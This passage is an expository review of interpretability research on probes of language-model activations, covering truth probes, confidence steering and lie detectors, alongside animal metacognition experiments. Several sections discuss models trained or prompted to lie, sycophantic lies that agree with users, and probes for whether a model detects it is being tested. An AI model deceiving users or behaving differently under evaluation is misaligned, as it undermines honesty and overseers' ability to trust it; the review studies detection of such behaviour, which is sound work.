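Villuri and colleagues conclude that, at the scales they tested, access to the output probabilities recovers nearly everything. The short paths are an exception. On these, the margin scored 0.087 above chance and the probe scored 0.204 above chance, so less than half of what the probe found appeared in the output scores. When a model works something out only partly, the result may be present in the activations but have little effect on which answer the model chooses.

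### What activations add to the rest

A probe can have a lower AUROC than the output and still contribute something new, or have a higher one and contribute very little. The more useful quantity is the gain from combining them:

gain = AUROC(output and activations) − AUROC(output alone).

A probe can add much less to what the output already reveals than its own score suggests. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, a probe's scores have a correlation of 0.55 with the quality of the model's next-word predictions, but only 0.28 after controlling for the model's confidence in its output. The share of variance explained falls from about 30% to 8%.

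Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, described the output much more fully, in five parts: the answer, its form, its wording, the model's probabilities together with the agreement among repeated samples, and the prompt. They trained a classifier on each part and another to combine the five scores. Then they added a sixth score, from a probe on the activations, and measured how much better the combination predicted errors.

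They used two cybersecurity tasks, open recall and multiple choice. In open recall, the model had to name the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and a response counted as an error if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The last column below gives the gain as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Task and model | Output only | Activations only | Both | Gain | Share of possible gain |
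|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 | 14% |
| Recall, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 | 14% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 | 16% |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 | 17% |

On recall, the activations alone predicted errors very well but added almost nothing to predictions based on the output. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that a probe's standalone score doesn't establish its added value. But the last column suggests that the activations were about equally useful in both tasks. The gain on recall was about a tenth as large mainly because predictions from the output alone left so little room for improvement.

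The recall task is also an odd test of what a model represents, because a classifier that saw only the identifiers reached 0.983 for Qwen. The same identifiers could appear in training and test data, so the classifier could learn which ones were fabricated. The multiple-choice task is more informative.

The size of the gain depends on what the researchers count as output. Llama usually explained its choice. The activations added 0.060 when the description of the output included only the text of the chosen option, and 0.039 when it also included the explanation. The text classifiers used only word and character frequencies, so a classifier that made better use of the explanations might reduce the gain further.

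Simple features of the text sometimes predict correctness better than probes do. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, predicted which of the 4B model's conclusions were correct with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for probes. The models' failures were mostly fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to recognize from the text.

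### Scoring the output fairly

Scoring the output poorly can exaggerate how much activations add. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the average difference in activations between correct and wrong answers to 50 questions and used it to choose answers in multiple-choice tests. Across five models, this method beat the models' own probabilities by up to 32 percentage points on factual questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B from 48% to 80%.

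Those probabilities came from an unfavourable test. For each option, the researchers measured the length-adjusted probability that the model would continue the question with those words, without showing it the other options. This score depends on how common the wording is as well as on whether the answer is right, so a correct answer in unusual words can score lower than a wrong one in familiar words.

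A fairer baseline would show the models all the options, labeled with letters, and compare the probabilities they assign to the letters, which is closer to how a person takes the test. The models might have scored higher that way, so the 32-point advantage is weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Choosing answers by their probability works badly there because people often write the wrong answers. A direction fitted to 50 TruthfulQA questions raised the accuracy of three small models by 38 to 45 points, while one fitted to science questions raised it by only 5 to 13. The larger gain may reflect knowledge the models fail to express, but the direction could also have learned how correct answers on this test tend to sound. Fitting a direction to the answers alone would help distinguish between these explanations.

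*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) makes a broader claim from a similar comparison. Its probes have AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97, while P(True) and semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning, reach 0.44 to 0.64. It concludes that the signal exists internally but that the outputs do not express it. Low scores from two output measures are weak evidence for such a general claim. An AUROC of 0.44 is worse than guessing, which may mean that the model could not follow the P(True) question. A logit margin or a classifier trained on several output signals could also do better.

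### Two answers to one question

Gekhman and colleagues designed *K* to compare answers to the same question, so a probe gains nothing by detecting that the question is hard. Kirin made the same kind of comparison between attempts at a logic puzzle, and the results show how much the choice of comparison matters.

Across puzzles, adding the activations to a baseline that used only the model's confidence in its own tokens raised the AUROC by 0.153 on the larger of two sets. About two-thirds of that gain disappeared when the baseline also included features of the puzzle, such as proof depth. The remaining gain is the small and uncertain improvement reported earlier.

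Given two attempts at the same puzzle, a probe on the model's activations picked the correct one 74% of the time. Token confidence and the puzzle's features together picked it only 52% of the time, so token confidence doesn't account for the probe's success.

Kirin then tried to find out what the probe had detected. In 78% of the set's 237 pairs, the incorrect attempt reached a final answer first. The probe chose correctly in 76% of those pairs and 52% of the others. The probe read only the first 48 tokens, and nearly all the attempts stated an answer after that point, so it may have been detecting that an attempt was about to rush to a conclusion. That would be information about the particular attempt rather than the puzzle, but it would not be knowledge of the right answer.

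The signal was also visible in the text, since a classifier that used only word frequencies in the same 48 tokens picked the correct attempt in 75% of the test pairs. Comparing attempts at the same question does not remove the visible differences between them, so this comparison also needs a text baseline.

The output can also contain the answer earlier than a researcher expects. In an older test, Kirin cut off each attempt at the line marked as the final answer and treated the probe's result as a forecast. A later check found that 56% of the attempts stated the correct conclusion before that line, so the probe could have been detecting the stated answer rather than predicting it.

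A probe's forecast may be genuine and still become redundant. Once the model had finished several attempts at a puzzle, the agreement among its answers was a good guide to when it should abstain, and the early probe added no measurable improvement. The probe could still save compute when running several full attempts would take too much.

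## Whether truth probes carry over to new material

Researchers can also expose a learned cue by testing a probe on material unlike its training data, much as monkeys were tested by offering them the uncertainty response in tasks where they had never used it. Researchers have done this most often with truth probes. To build one, they collect undisputedly true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and a similar number of false ones. They train the probe to separate true from false using a model's activations, usually at or near each statement's last token. If the probe also works on other topics, they may conclude that the model represents truth.

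### Properties that travel with truth

Other properties can separate the statements in such a set almost as well as truth does. One widely used collection, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, covers six subjects, including animals, cities and chemical elements. They made most of the false statements by replacing a term in a true statement with a random wrong one, as in "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". The true version is usually also more probable as text and more familiar. Few of the statements contain "not", so a probe could just as well learn "true and free of negation" as "true".

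Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list more candidates, such as "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". Better data can rule out some but not all of these, because researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of. Control tasks with random labels don't expose such cues, just as they don't expose topic or difficulty.

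When a model writes the statements itself, their truth also correlates with whether the model is following instructions. Developers train chatbots to be honest, so a false answer usually breaks an instruction as well.

### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tested the simplest of these possibilities. They trained probes on affirmative statements using LLaMA 30B, a Meta model from 2023, and tested them on a subject left out of training, first with affirmative statements and then with the same statements negated. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score about 50.

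| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6 | 40.8 | 72.2 | 55.5 |
| Fourth from last | 82.1 | 37.3 | 76.6 | 46.0 |
| Eighth from last | 81.0 | 37.3 | 74.2 | 43.1 |

Five of the six scores on negated statements are below chance, so those probes were often systematically wrong. A probe would behave this way if it detected whether "the earth" and "orbits the sun" belong together, because it would then label "the earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true. After the researchers added the affirmative versions of the test facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

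They also tried contrast-consistent search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It looks for a probe that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to 1. At the last layer, the resulting probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true. It had learned to detect negation. The method's requirement is too weak to single out truth, because for any property *P*,

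Pr(*x* is true and has *P*) + Pr(*x* is false or lacks *P*) = 1.

A probe for "true and commonly believed" would therefore be just as consistent as a probe for truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that their probes had probably learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training data. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, replies that any learned feature carries this risk. For example, the language model BERT learned to predict whether one sentence follows from another partly from the words they shared. Yetman adds that a correlate can still carry real information. Cells in the brain's first visual area respond to patterns of light on the retina, yet the brain uses their activity as information about objects. One probe's failure is also poor evidence that a model lacks the information, since another probe might find it.

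Yetman is right that the negation result does not show that models have no representation of truth, and Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether models have beliefs as an open question. But the reply is little help to anyone who wants a lie detector, because a detector of common belief would fail on popular misconceptions, where a detector of truth would be most useful. The comparison with vision also holds only if the system uses the correlate as information about truth, which a probe cannot establish.

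Later work supports Yetman's point about trying other probes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes' AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers carried over well. A researcher who tested only layer 7 would have wrongly concluded that probes on this model don't carry over to negated statements. The choice of layer does not fully explain the earlier failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed late layers. Their older model or more varied statements may have made the difference.

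### One signal or several

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) tests probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct, using seven sets of questions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probes transferred well among three sets of general factual questions but poorly between those sets and questions on biology or mathematics.

The researchers then compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored below 0.5, but the probes for two of the sets of factual questions scored above 0.7 with each other. Azizian and colleagues conclude that models probably have several irreconcilable "geometries of truth".

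"Orthogonal" overstates this result. The activations have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value, so a cosine of 0.4 suggests considerable overlap. Cosine similarity also explained only 35% of the variation in how well probes carried over.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) explains why the cosine between two probes is a weak guide to transfer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the activations in the study vary mostly along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so a probe's weights on the other dimensions change the cosine but hardly affect the probe's scores. When Ying and colleagues weighted each dimension by how much the test data vary along it, the similarity between two probes accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. The weighted measure is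 the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so it should predict transfer well whenever one of the probes is accurate on those data. It describes the failures better than the plain cosine does, but it doesn't explain what causes them.

Ying and colleagues also argue that a model may have a general truth signal even when a probe fails to transfer. Their probes carried over between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the sets together did well on all of them. They take this as evidence of a general truth direction that training on separate sets had missed.

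But joint training can succeed even when the tasks share no signal. Suppose that direction *a* separates right from wrong answers in mathematics and never varies in trivia, while direction *b* separates them in trivia and never varies in mathematics. A probe along *a* + *b* will be perfect on both tasks, although it combines two unrelated signals. Azizian and colleagues found a similar pattern. One probe trained on all seven tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes, and only slightly worse than each task's own probe. When they left a task out of training, performance on it fell substantially.

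A probe that works on a subject absent from its training data gives better evidence of a shared signal, and Ying and colleagues' first result is of this kind. Such success is also ambiguous, because another cue may accompany truth in both the training data and the new subject. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements for four of the five kinds of truth, and if its false sentences share a style, a probe could use that style in all four.

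Poulis and colleagues give clearer evidence of separate signals because they varied the task but kept the subject the same. They used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations for the longer lists therefore contained a usable signal that the first probe missed. The model may represent the result of a count differently from a stored fact. But longer lists also make longer sentences, so a change in surface features could explain part of the failure.

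### More realistic falsehoods

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes merely detect unlikely sentences. It rebuilt the statements for five of Azaria and Mitchell's topics, keeping facts to which the model assigned fairly high probability and replacing the random false terms with ones that made the sentence about as likely as the true version, or more likely. Probes trained on the original statements averaged 74% accuracy on the new ones at the best layer of Llama 2 7B, compared with about 83% on the originals. For animals, accuracy fell from about 78% to 58%. Implausible falsehoods had made the original test easier, but likelihood alone does not explain the probes' accuracy.

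The researchers then used sentences the models had written. They asked each model a set of TriviaQA questions ten times, kept only the questions it answered correctly about half the time, and trained new probes on the answers. Average accuracy was at most 59%, and adjusting the cut-off did not help. Servedio and colleagues conclude that the probes generalise poorly to model-generated text.

The low scores may be due more to the choice of questions than to the realism of the text. Each question came with both right and wrong answers, so a probe could not raise its score by recognising easy questions. The models also answered these questions inconsistently, and may have had no internal judgement of the answers for a probe to detect. Because the new probes had trained on the same kind of answer, the low scores do not solely reflect a failure to carry over from artificial sentences to natural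 ones. They suggest that the earlier tests made the problem look too easy, but they are weak evidence about a model's ordinary output, which includes many answers that it gives consistently.

### The wording of the prompt

New material can also mean the same statements in a different prompt. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's activations distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually build these probes from the difference between two average activations, the same method used for the Llama trivia probe and many truth probes.

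Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and placed them around identical task text, which gave 36 directions for each model. Directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built from different wordings. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more aware of being tested with one wording (a correlation of +0.94 with size) and less aware with another (−0.82). Only 0.8% of the variation in scores came from differences between the four models.

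Adding test items would hardly help, because the main problem is that different wordings rank the models differently. Noël estimates that a study with one wording scores 0.018 on a scale where 1 is a perfectly reliable comparison. Unlimited test items would raise this only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

These figures concern evaluation awareness in small models, so truth probes may be more stable, but the evidence is mixed. Poulis and colleagues found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement, and some probes did much worse. By contrast, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that truth probes trained on plain text still worked on similar statements in chat format, with AUROCs of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. It also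 cautions that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Good transfer between formats doesn't rule this out, because a likely sentence usually remains likely in chat format.

### Setting truth against its companions

A more direct test makes the suspected cue point the wrong way. Suppose that being true raises a probe's score by 1 unit and following instructions raises it by 2, with bell-shaped noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The result then depends on how the two go together in the test:

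| In the test set | Average lead of true statements | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| True statements follow instructions, false ones do not | 3 | 0.98 |
| All statements follow instructions equally | 1 | 0.76 |
| False statements follow instructions, true ones do not | −1 | 0.24 |

This probe carries information about truth, yet it ranks most pairs backwards in the last row. A score well below 0.5 is therefore strong evidence that the probe uses a cue, but it does not show that the probe lacks information about truth. A score near 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the effects of the cue and truth may cancel out, or the new task may use a signal that was absent from the probe's training data.

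von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built several such tests. They asked three models factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once while playing a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as true if it matched what the model says as an assistant. Most published probes separated the two kinds of answer well, but every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt. A probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both answers after the same character prompt.

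Three further tests each set truth against one cue:

- For likelihood, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the likelier continuation.
- For a character's belief, the prompt describes someone who privately believes, for instance, that 7 × 6 = 13.
- For compliance, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)" above "[11]".

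The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for the researchers' own probe and four of the earlier ones, described by their training data.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
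| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements in a chat, plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row shows the new probe, whose training data include yes-or-no questions where the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. The wrong answer then follows the instruction and is likely, but the training label is still based on which answer is factually correct. "Yes" and "no" together receive more than 99% of the probability on these questions. Almost the only other difference from the first row's training data is an added subject, chemical elements.

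Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that this design partly explains the perfect scores on likelihood and compliance. The 0.976 is more impressive, because the training data contained no role-play. But a probe can pass all three tests while relying on a cue that none of them covers. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

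Results on prompted lies may also not carry over to lies that a model was trained to tell. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to lie and gathered evidence that each still believed the opposite of what it said. When a prompt asked for the lie, lie detectors worked better on more capable models. But every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the trained lies. A trained lie needs no instruction in the prompt, so a probe that had learned to recognise such instructions would fail. The training might also have changed how the model represents its answers, which would make even a probe that does track truth fail.

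Studies can differ on which answer a probe should flag. Ying and colleagues told a model to pretend to be dishonest and counted its true statements as lies, because those went against the user's expectations. Von Klinski and colleagues would count the same statements as honest. A probe that tracked factual truth perfectly would score close to 1 under one scheme and close to 0 under the other. A researcher therefore has to settle what the labels mean before calling a low score a failure of transfer.

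### Balanced labels and misleading questions

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026) tried to remove every cue in the answer at once. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of a model's answers and trained probes to predict whether that word was the right verdict. Each word followed half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so neither the answer nor the added word alone could predict the label.

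After training on TriviaQA, these probes beat ordinary ones in five of six tests on new sets of questions. On one set, their AUROC for Gemma 2 2B was 0.745, compared with 0.654 for the ordinary probes. The ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA itself for two of the three models, which would be expected if they relied on features specific to that dataset. But the two kinds of probe read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

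Balancing the labels does not remove cues as completely as Bhandari and colleagues suggest. Suppose that 70% of short answers are correct and 70% of long ones are wrong. A probe could predict "right verdict" whenever a short answer came with "True" or a long one with "False", and it would be right 70% of the time using only the answer's length and the verdict. The small neural networks that produced the best results can combine length and verdict this way, but a linear probe cannot unless the model's activations already combine them, so the linear probes are safer evidence. The best type of linear probe scored between 0.61 and 0.71 on TriviaQA and between 0.56 and 0.70 on the new questions.

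*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to probes that predict what a request requires of an AI system: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs some calculation or comparison, and whether it changes anything in the world. On ordinary requests, the probes got all three right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time across four models.

The researchers then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests looking up live data, but the request already contains the number it asks for. The probes' accuracy fell to 58–62%, so they had relied partly on wording, although the new requests may also have been harder for other reasons. The accuracy of classifiers that used only the text fell much further, from 83–86% to 36–39%. The probes beat the best of these classifiers by 7 to 9 points on ordinary requests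 and by 20 to 24 points on misleading ones. Without the text classifiers for comparison, the probes' accuracy of about 60% would have looked like a simple failure to carry over.

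## Intervening on brains and on model activations

A probe can work on every new topic and still detect something the model never uses. To test whether a confidence signal affects behaviour, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the subject declines more or less often. Neuroscientists have done this in rats and monkeys by silencing small brain areas. The equivalent in language models is steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs.

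The intervention should not change performance on the first-order task. A drug that blurs a monkey's vision will cause more errors, and a monkey that monitors itself well should then decline more tests. That increase would show only that the monkey saw less well.

Even when accuracy holds steady, counting declined tests is not enough, because the intervention may have moved the criterion for declining and left the signal as it was. Take a system that faces 100 questions it cannot answer and 100 it can:

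| | Unknown questions declined | Known questions declined | Share of all questions declined | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 60 | 20 | 40% | 1.1 |
| After a shift in criterion | 80 | 40 | 60% | 1.1 |
| After loss of the signal | 40 | 40 | 40% | 0 |

A researcher who only counted declined questions would notice the shift in criterion and miss the loss of the signal altogether.

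### Recordings of confidence in the brain

In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons in the Parietal Cortex*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) had macaques judge the direction of moving dots. On some trials, the monkeys could opt out for a small, guaranteed reward. The neurons that represented the forming decision also encoded the degree of certainty about it.

Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023), in *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, describe the firing pattern in such experiments. A neuron that favours rightward motion, for example, fires most when the monkey goes on to choose right, less when it takes the sure reward, and least when it chooses left. Opting out therefore falls between the two answers on a single scale. The simulated animal with two cut-offs shows the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't require a second group of neurons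 that monitors the first. Webb and colleagues also used rewards to train an artificial network on a similar task, and it came to represent its decision and its confidence with one variable.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) recorded many parietal neurons at once and found that the neurons' activity shortly before a monkey reports its choice carries information about whether the choice is correct (*A population representation of the confidence in a decision*).

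In rats, the evidence comes mainly from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps to predict rewards. Adam Kepecs and colleagues reported in 2008 that the firing of many neurons there varies with a rat's confidence in a decision about smells. In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues argue that a signal can support metacognition only if it is abstract, meaning that it arises whichever sense supplies the evidence and guides more than one kind of behaviour. They report that orbitofrontal neurons meet this standard, so the signal is unlikely to be tied to particular smells. However, recordings, like probes, show only that the information is present.

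### Silencing the signal

In *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, Komura, Nikkuni and colleagues (2013) recorded from the pulvinar, a visual area deep in the brain, while monkeys sorted visual stimuli. Most of the responses did not depend on what the monkey saw, but they were weaker when it chose to escape the test. When the researchers silenced the pulvinar, the monkeys escaped more often but sorted the stimuli just as accurately as before.

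Either the loss of a confidence signal or a shift in criterion could produce this result. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, point out that the monkeys may have become less willing to take risks, or less attentive. The effect appeared only for targets on the side opposite the silenced pulvinar, which counts against a general fear of risk and better fits a reluctance to choose that side. *Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* (2024) reports such a bias in two macaques after researchers silenced part of the pulvinar on one side.

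Lak and colleagues designed a task that measures a rat's choice and, on the same trial, its confidence in that choice, based on how long it waits for a reward. The rat sniffed a mixture of two odours and went left or right, depending on which was stronger. Water followed a correct choice after an unpredictable delay of between half a second and eight seconds, while a wrong choice brought neither water nor any signal of the error. The researchers also withheld the water on 10% to 15% of correct trials, so they could measure how long the rat was willing to wait after correct choices as well as wrong ones.

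A rat that is more confident should wait longer. Lak and colleagues worked out the best waiting time for a rat that gives up once the water it can expect by waiting falls below what it could earn by starting again:

waiting time = *τ* ln[ (*C* / (1 − *C*)) × ((1 − *κτ*) / *κτ*) ].

Here *C* is the rat's confidence that it chose correctly, *τ* is the time constant of the delays (1.5 seconds), and *κ* is the average rate of reward in the session. If *κτ* is 0.2, a rat should wait 5.4 seconds if it is 90% confident and 2.7 seconds if it is 60% confident.

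The ten rats' behaviour closely matched the model. They waited longer after correct choices than after errors on the same mixture, so the mixture alone did not determine how long they waited. As the mixtures got easier, they waited longer after correct choices and gave up sooner after errors. The model predicts this because an error on an easy mixture usually means that the rat's impression fell only just on the wrong side of the boundary.

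The researchers then silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in four rats with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity. The rats' average accuracy and waiting time did not change, but they now waited less after correct choices and longer after errors, so their waiting times were a poorer guide to whether they were right. This is the loss of signal in the last row of the table, and neither caution nor impatience explains it. In three rats whose injections had missed the area, the drug had no such effect. In two others, the drug also reached an area that processes smells, and accuracy fell. Few rats were tested, but the comparison of injection sites makes a general effect of the drug unlikely.

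The experiment shows that choosing and waiting depend on partly separate areas of the brain. It is weaker evidence that one area monitors the other, because the confidence in the model comes straight from the rat's impression of the smell:

*C* = Φ(|*m′* − *b*| / *σ*),

where *m′* is the impression, *b* is the boundary between left and right, *σ* is the amount of noise and Φ is the share of the standard bell curve below a value. A rat could learn by simple association that impressions near the boundary seldom bring water, and so come to leave early after them. If the orbitofrontal cortex stored that association, silencing it would flatten the waiting times and leave the choices intact, just as Lak and colleagues found. The same argument applies to opting out and to betting. Any task that an animal can solve by linking the strength of an impression to an action will produce confidence-like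 behaviour, and neurons to match.

Lak and colleagues call the orbitofrontal cortex's role second-order, but they also think perceptual areas probably compute choice and confidence together and pass the result on. If so, the orbitofrontal cortex, which they silenced, turns a first-order signal into an expectation of reward.

Experiments on monkeys' memory have found a similar separation. Subias and colleagues describe work in which Kentaro Miyamoto and colleagues temporarily silenced parts of the frontal cortex. The monkeys remembered as well as before but judged their memories less accurately. Silencing one area affected judgments about pictures seen longer ago, silencing another affected judgments about recent ones, and silencing a third, at the very front of the brain, affected judgments about pictures the monkeys had not seen. A general loss of interest in betting should have affected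 all three kinds of judgment.

Two other interventions provide evidence about the cues that sceptics have proposed. In a study by Cai and colleagues, monkeys used their own response time as a guide to confidence only when the researchers disrupted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. This suggests that monkeys normally rely on something other than hesitation. David Washburn and colleagues disrupted a monkey's memory with magnetic pulses, and it still declined trials appropriately. Subias and colleagues say that this rules out external cues. But the result comes from one monkey, which may have been able to hear or feel the pulses and use them as a cue.

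### Predicting when a model abstains

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, drew on this animal research to design a four-phase experiment. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion on 1,000 SimpleQA questions, each rewritten with four possible answers.

In the first phase, the models had to answer every question. Kumaran and colleagues took the probability a model gave its chosen answer and used 1,000 separate questions to rescale it to match the model's accuracy as closely as possible. They call the result calibrated confidence. In a separate conversation, they showed the model its answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right, and its calibrated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones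 with an AUROC of 0.90.

The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt advised the model to play safe and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions.

The researchers then tried to predict these abstentions from the confidence they had measured in the first phase, when no such option existed. The basic model was

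Pr(abstain) = *σ*(*β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>C</sub> × confidence + *β*<sub>D</sub> × difficulty),

where *σ* squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They included difficulty as a rival explanation for the abstentions, and a fuller version of the formula added two more, a retrieval score and a summary of the question's meaning:

- Difficulty was the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o answered the question correctly, with the options in a different order each time.
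- The retrieval score measured how closely the question matched summaries of the Wikipedia articles that a search for it returned.
- Ten numbers summarised the question's meaning, taken from a small model that converts sentences into embeddings (lists of 384 numbers).

With all predictors included, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, about ten times that of any other predictor. This means that if GPT-4o abstained on half the questions at one level of confidence, it would abstain on about 27% at a level one standard deviation higher. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

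The comparison makes confidence look better than it should, because some of the other measures were weak. The search found no usable article for 32% of the questions, which then received a retrieval score of zero. The ten numbers kept only 23% of the variation in the embeddings, so the analysis left out much of what can be learned about a question from its wording. As with Ackerman's games, another model's confidence in the same questions would be a stronger measure to compare against.

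Gemma's activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, barely predicted its confidence. The signal arose only once the model had read the options, so it may partly reflect how plausible the wrong ones look, which any reader can judge. Embeddings of the question alone would not capture this plausibility, but the difficulty score would capture some of it, since it came from the same options.

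GPT-4o also made poor use of its confidence. It answered 434 questions and got 300 right, or 69.1%. Choosing 434 questions at random would have given about 276 right answers. Answering the 434 in which it was most confident in the first phase would have given roughly 94%, assuming bell-shaped distributions with the reported AUROC. Confidence was the best predictor of abstaining, but alone it explained only about 11% of the variation (pseudo-*R*²). GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs, a fair measure of whether it knows the answer, explained about 2%.

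### What the steering vector moved

The third phase tested cause and effect, using Gemma because the researchers needed access to its activations. They ranked questions by the margin between answering and abstaining:

*m* = probability of the likeliest answer − probability of abstaining.

The confidence vector came from 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high margins and 25 with low ones. It was the average activation at the last token of the prompt in the high-margin group minus the same average in the low-margin group. Adding this vector should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make it less so. The vector was kept small, at up to 6% of the usual size of the activations, and was tested on 500 other questions.

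Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. It abstained on 66.5% when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The effect was largest in the middle layers. A small change to the activations along one direction can therefore control whether this model abstains.

It is less clear that the direction represents confidence. In the high-margin group, Gemma's average confidence in its best answer was 0.64 and its average probability of abstaining was 0.12. In the low-margin group, these figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The groups therefore differed both in confidence and in how close the model was to abstaining, and the vector may reflect both differences. None of the 50 trials ended in an abstention, which reduces this concern, but the low-margin trials came close.

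Kumaran and colleagues support their reading by showing that steering towards high confidence raised the probability of the real answers as it lowered that of abstaining. But the five probabilities have to add up to 1, so anything that lowers one must raise the others. Gemma's averages without steering were 0.37 for the best answer and 0.25 for abstaining. Suppose steering does nothing except make option 5 less attractive:

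| | Best answer | Other three answers | Abstain | Best answer's share among the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 49% |
| After | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 49% |

"Confidence" in the best answer has risen by 7 points, but that answer's share among the four has not increased. The last column would help to tell the two explanations apart, because real confidence in an answer should raise its share.

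The mediation analysis has the same weakness. It splits an intervention's effect into the parts that pass through measured intermediate steps, called mediators. Kumaran and colleagues used two mediators. The first was the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. The second was the change in policy, meaning how much more or less likely the model was to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best answer.

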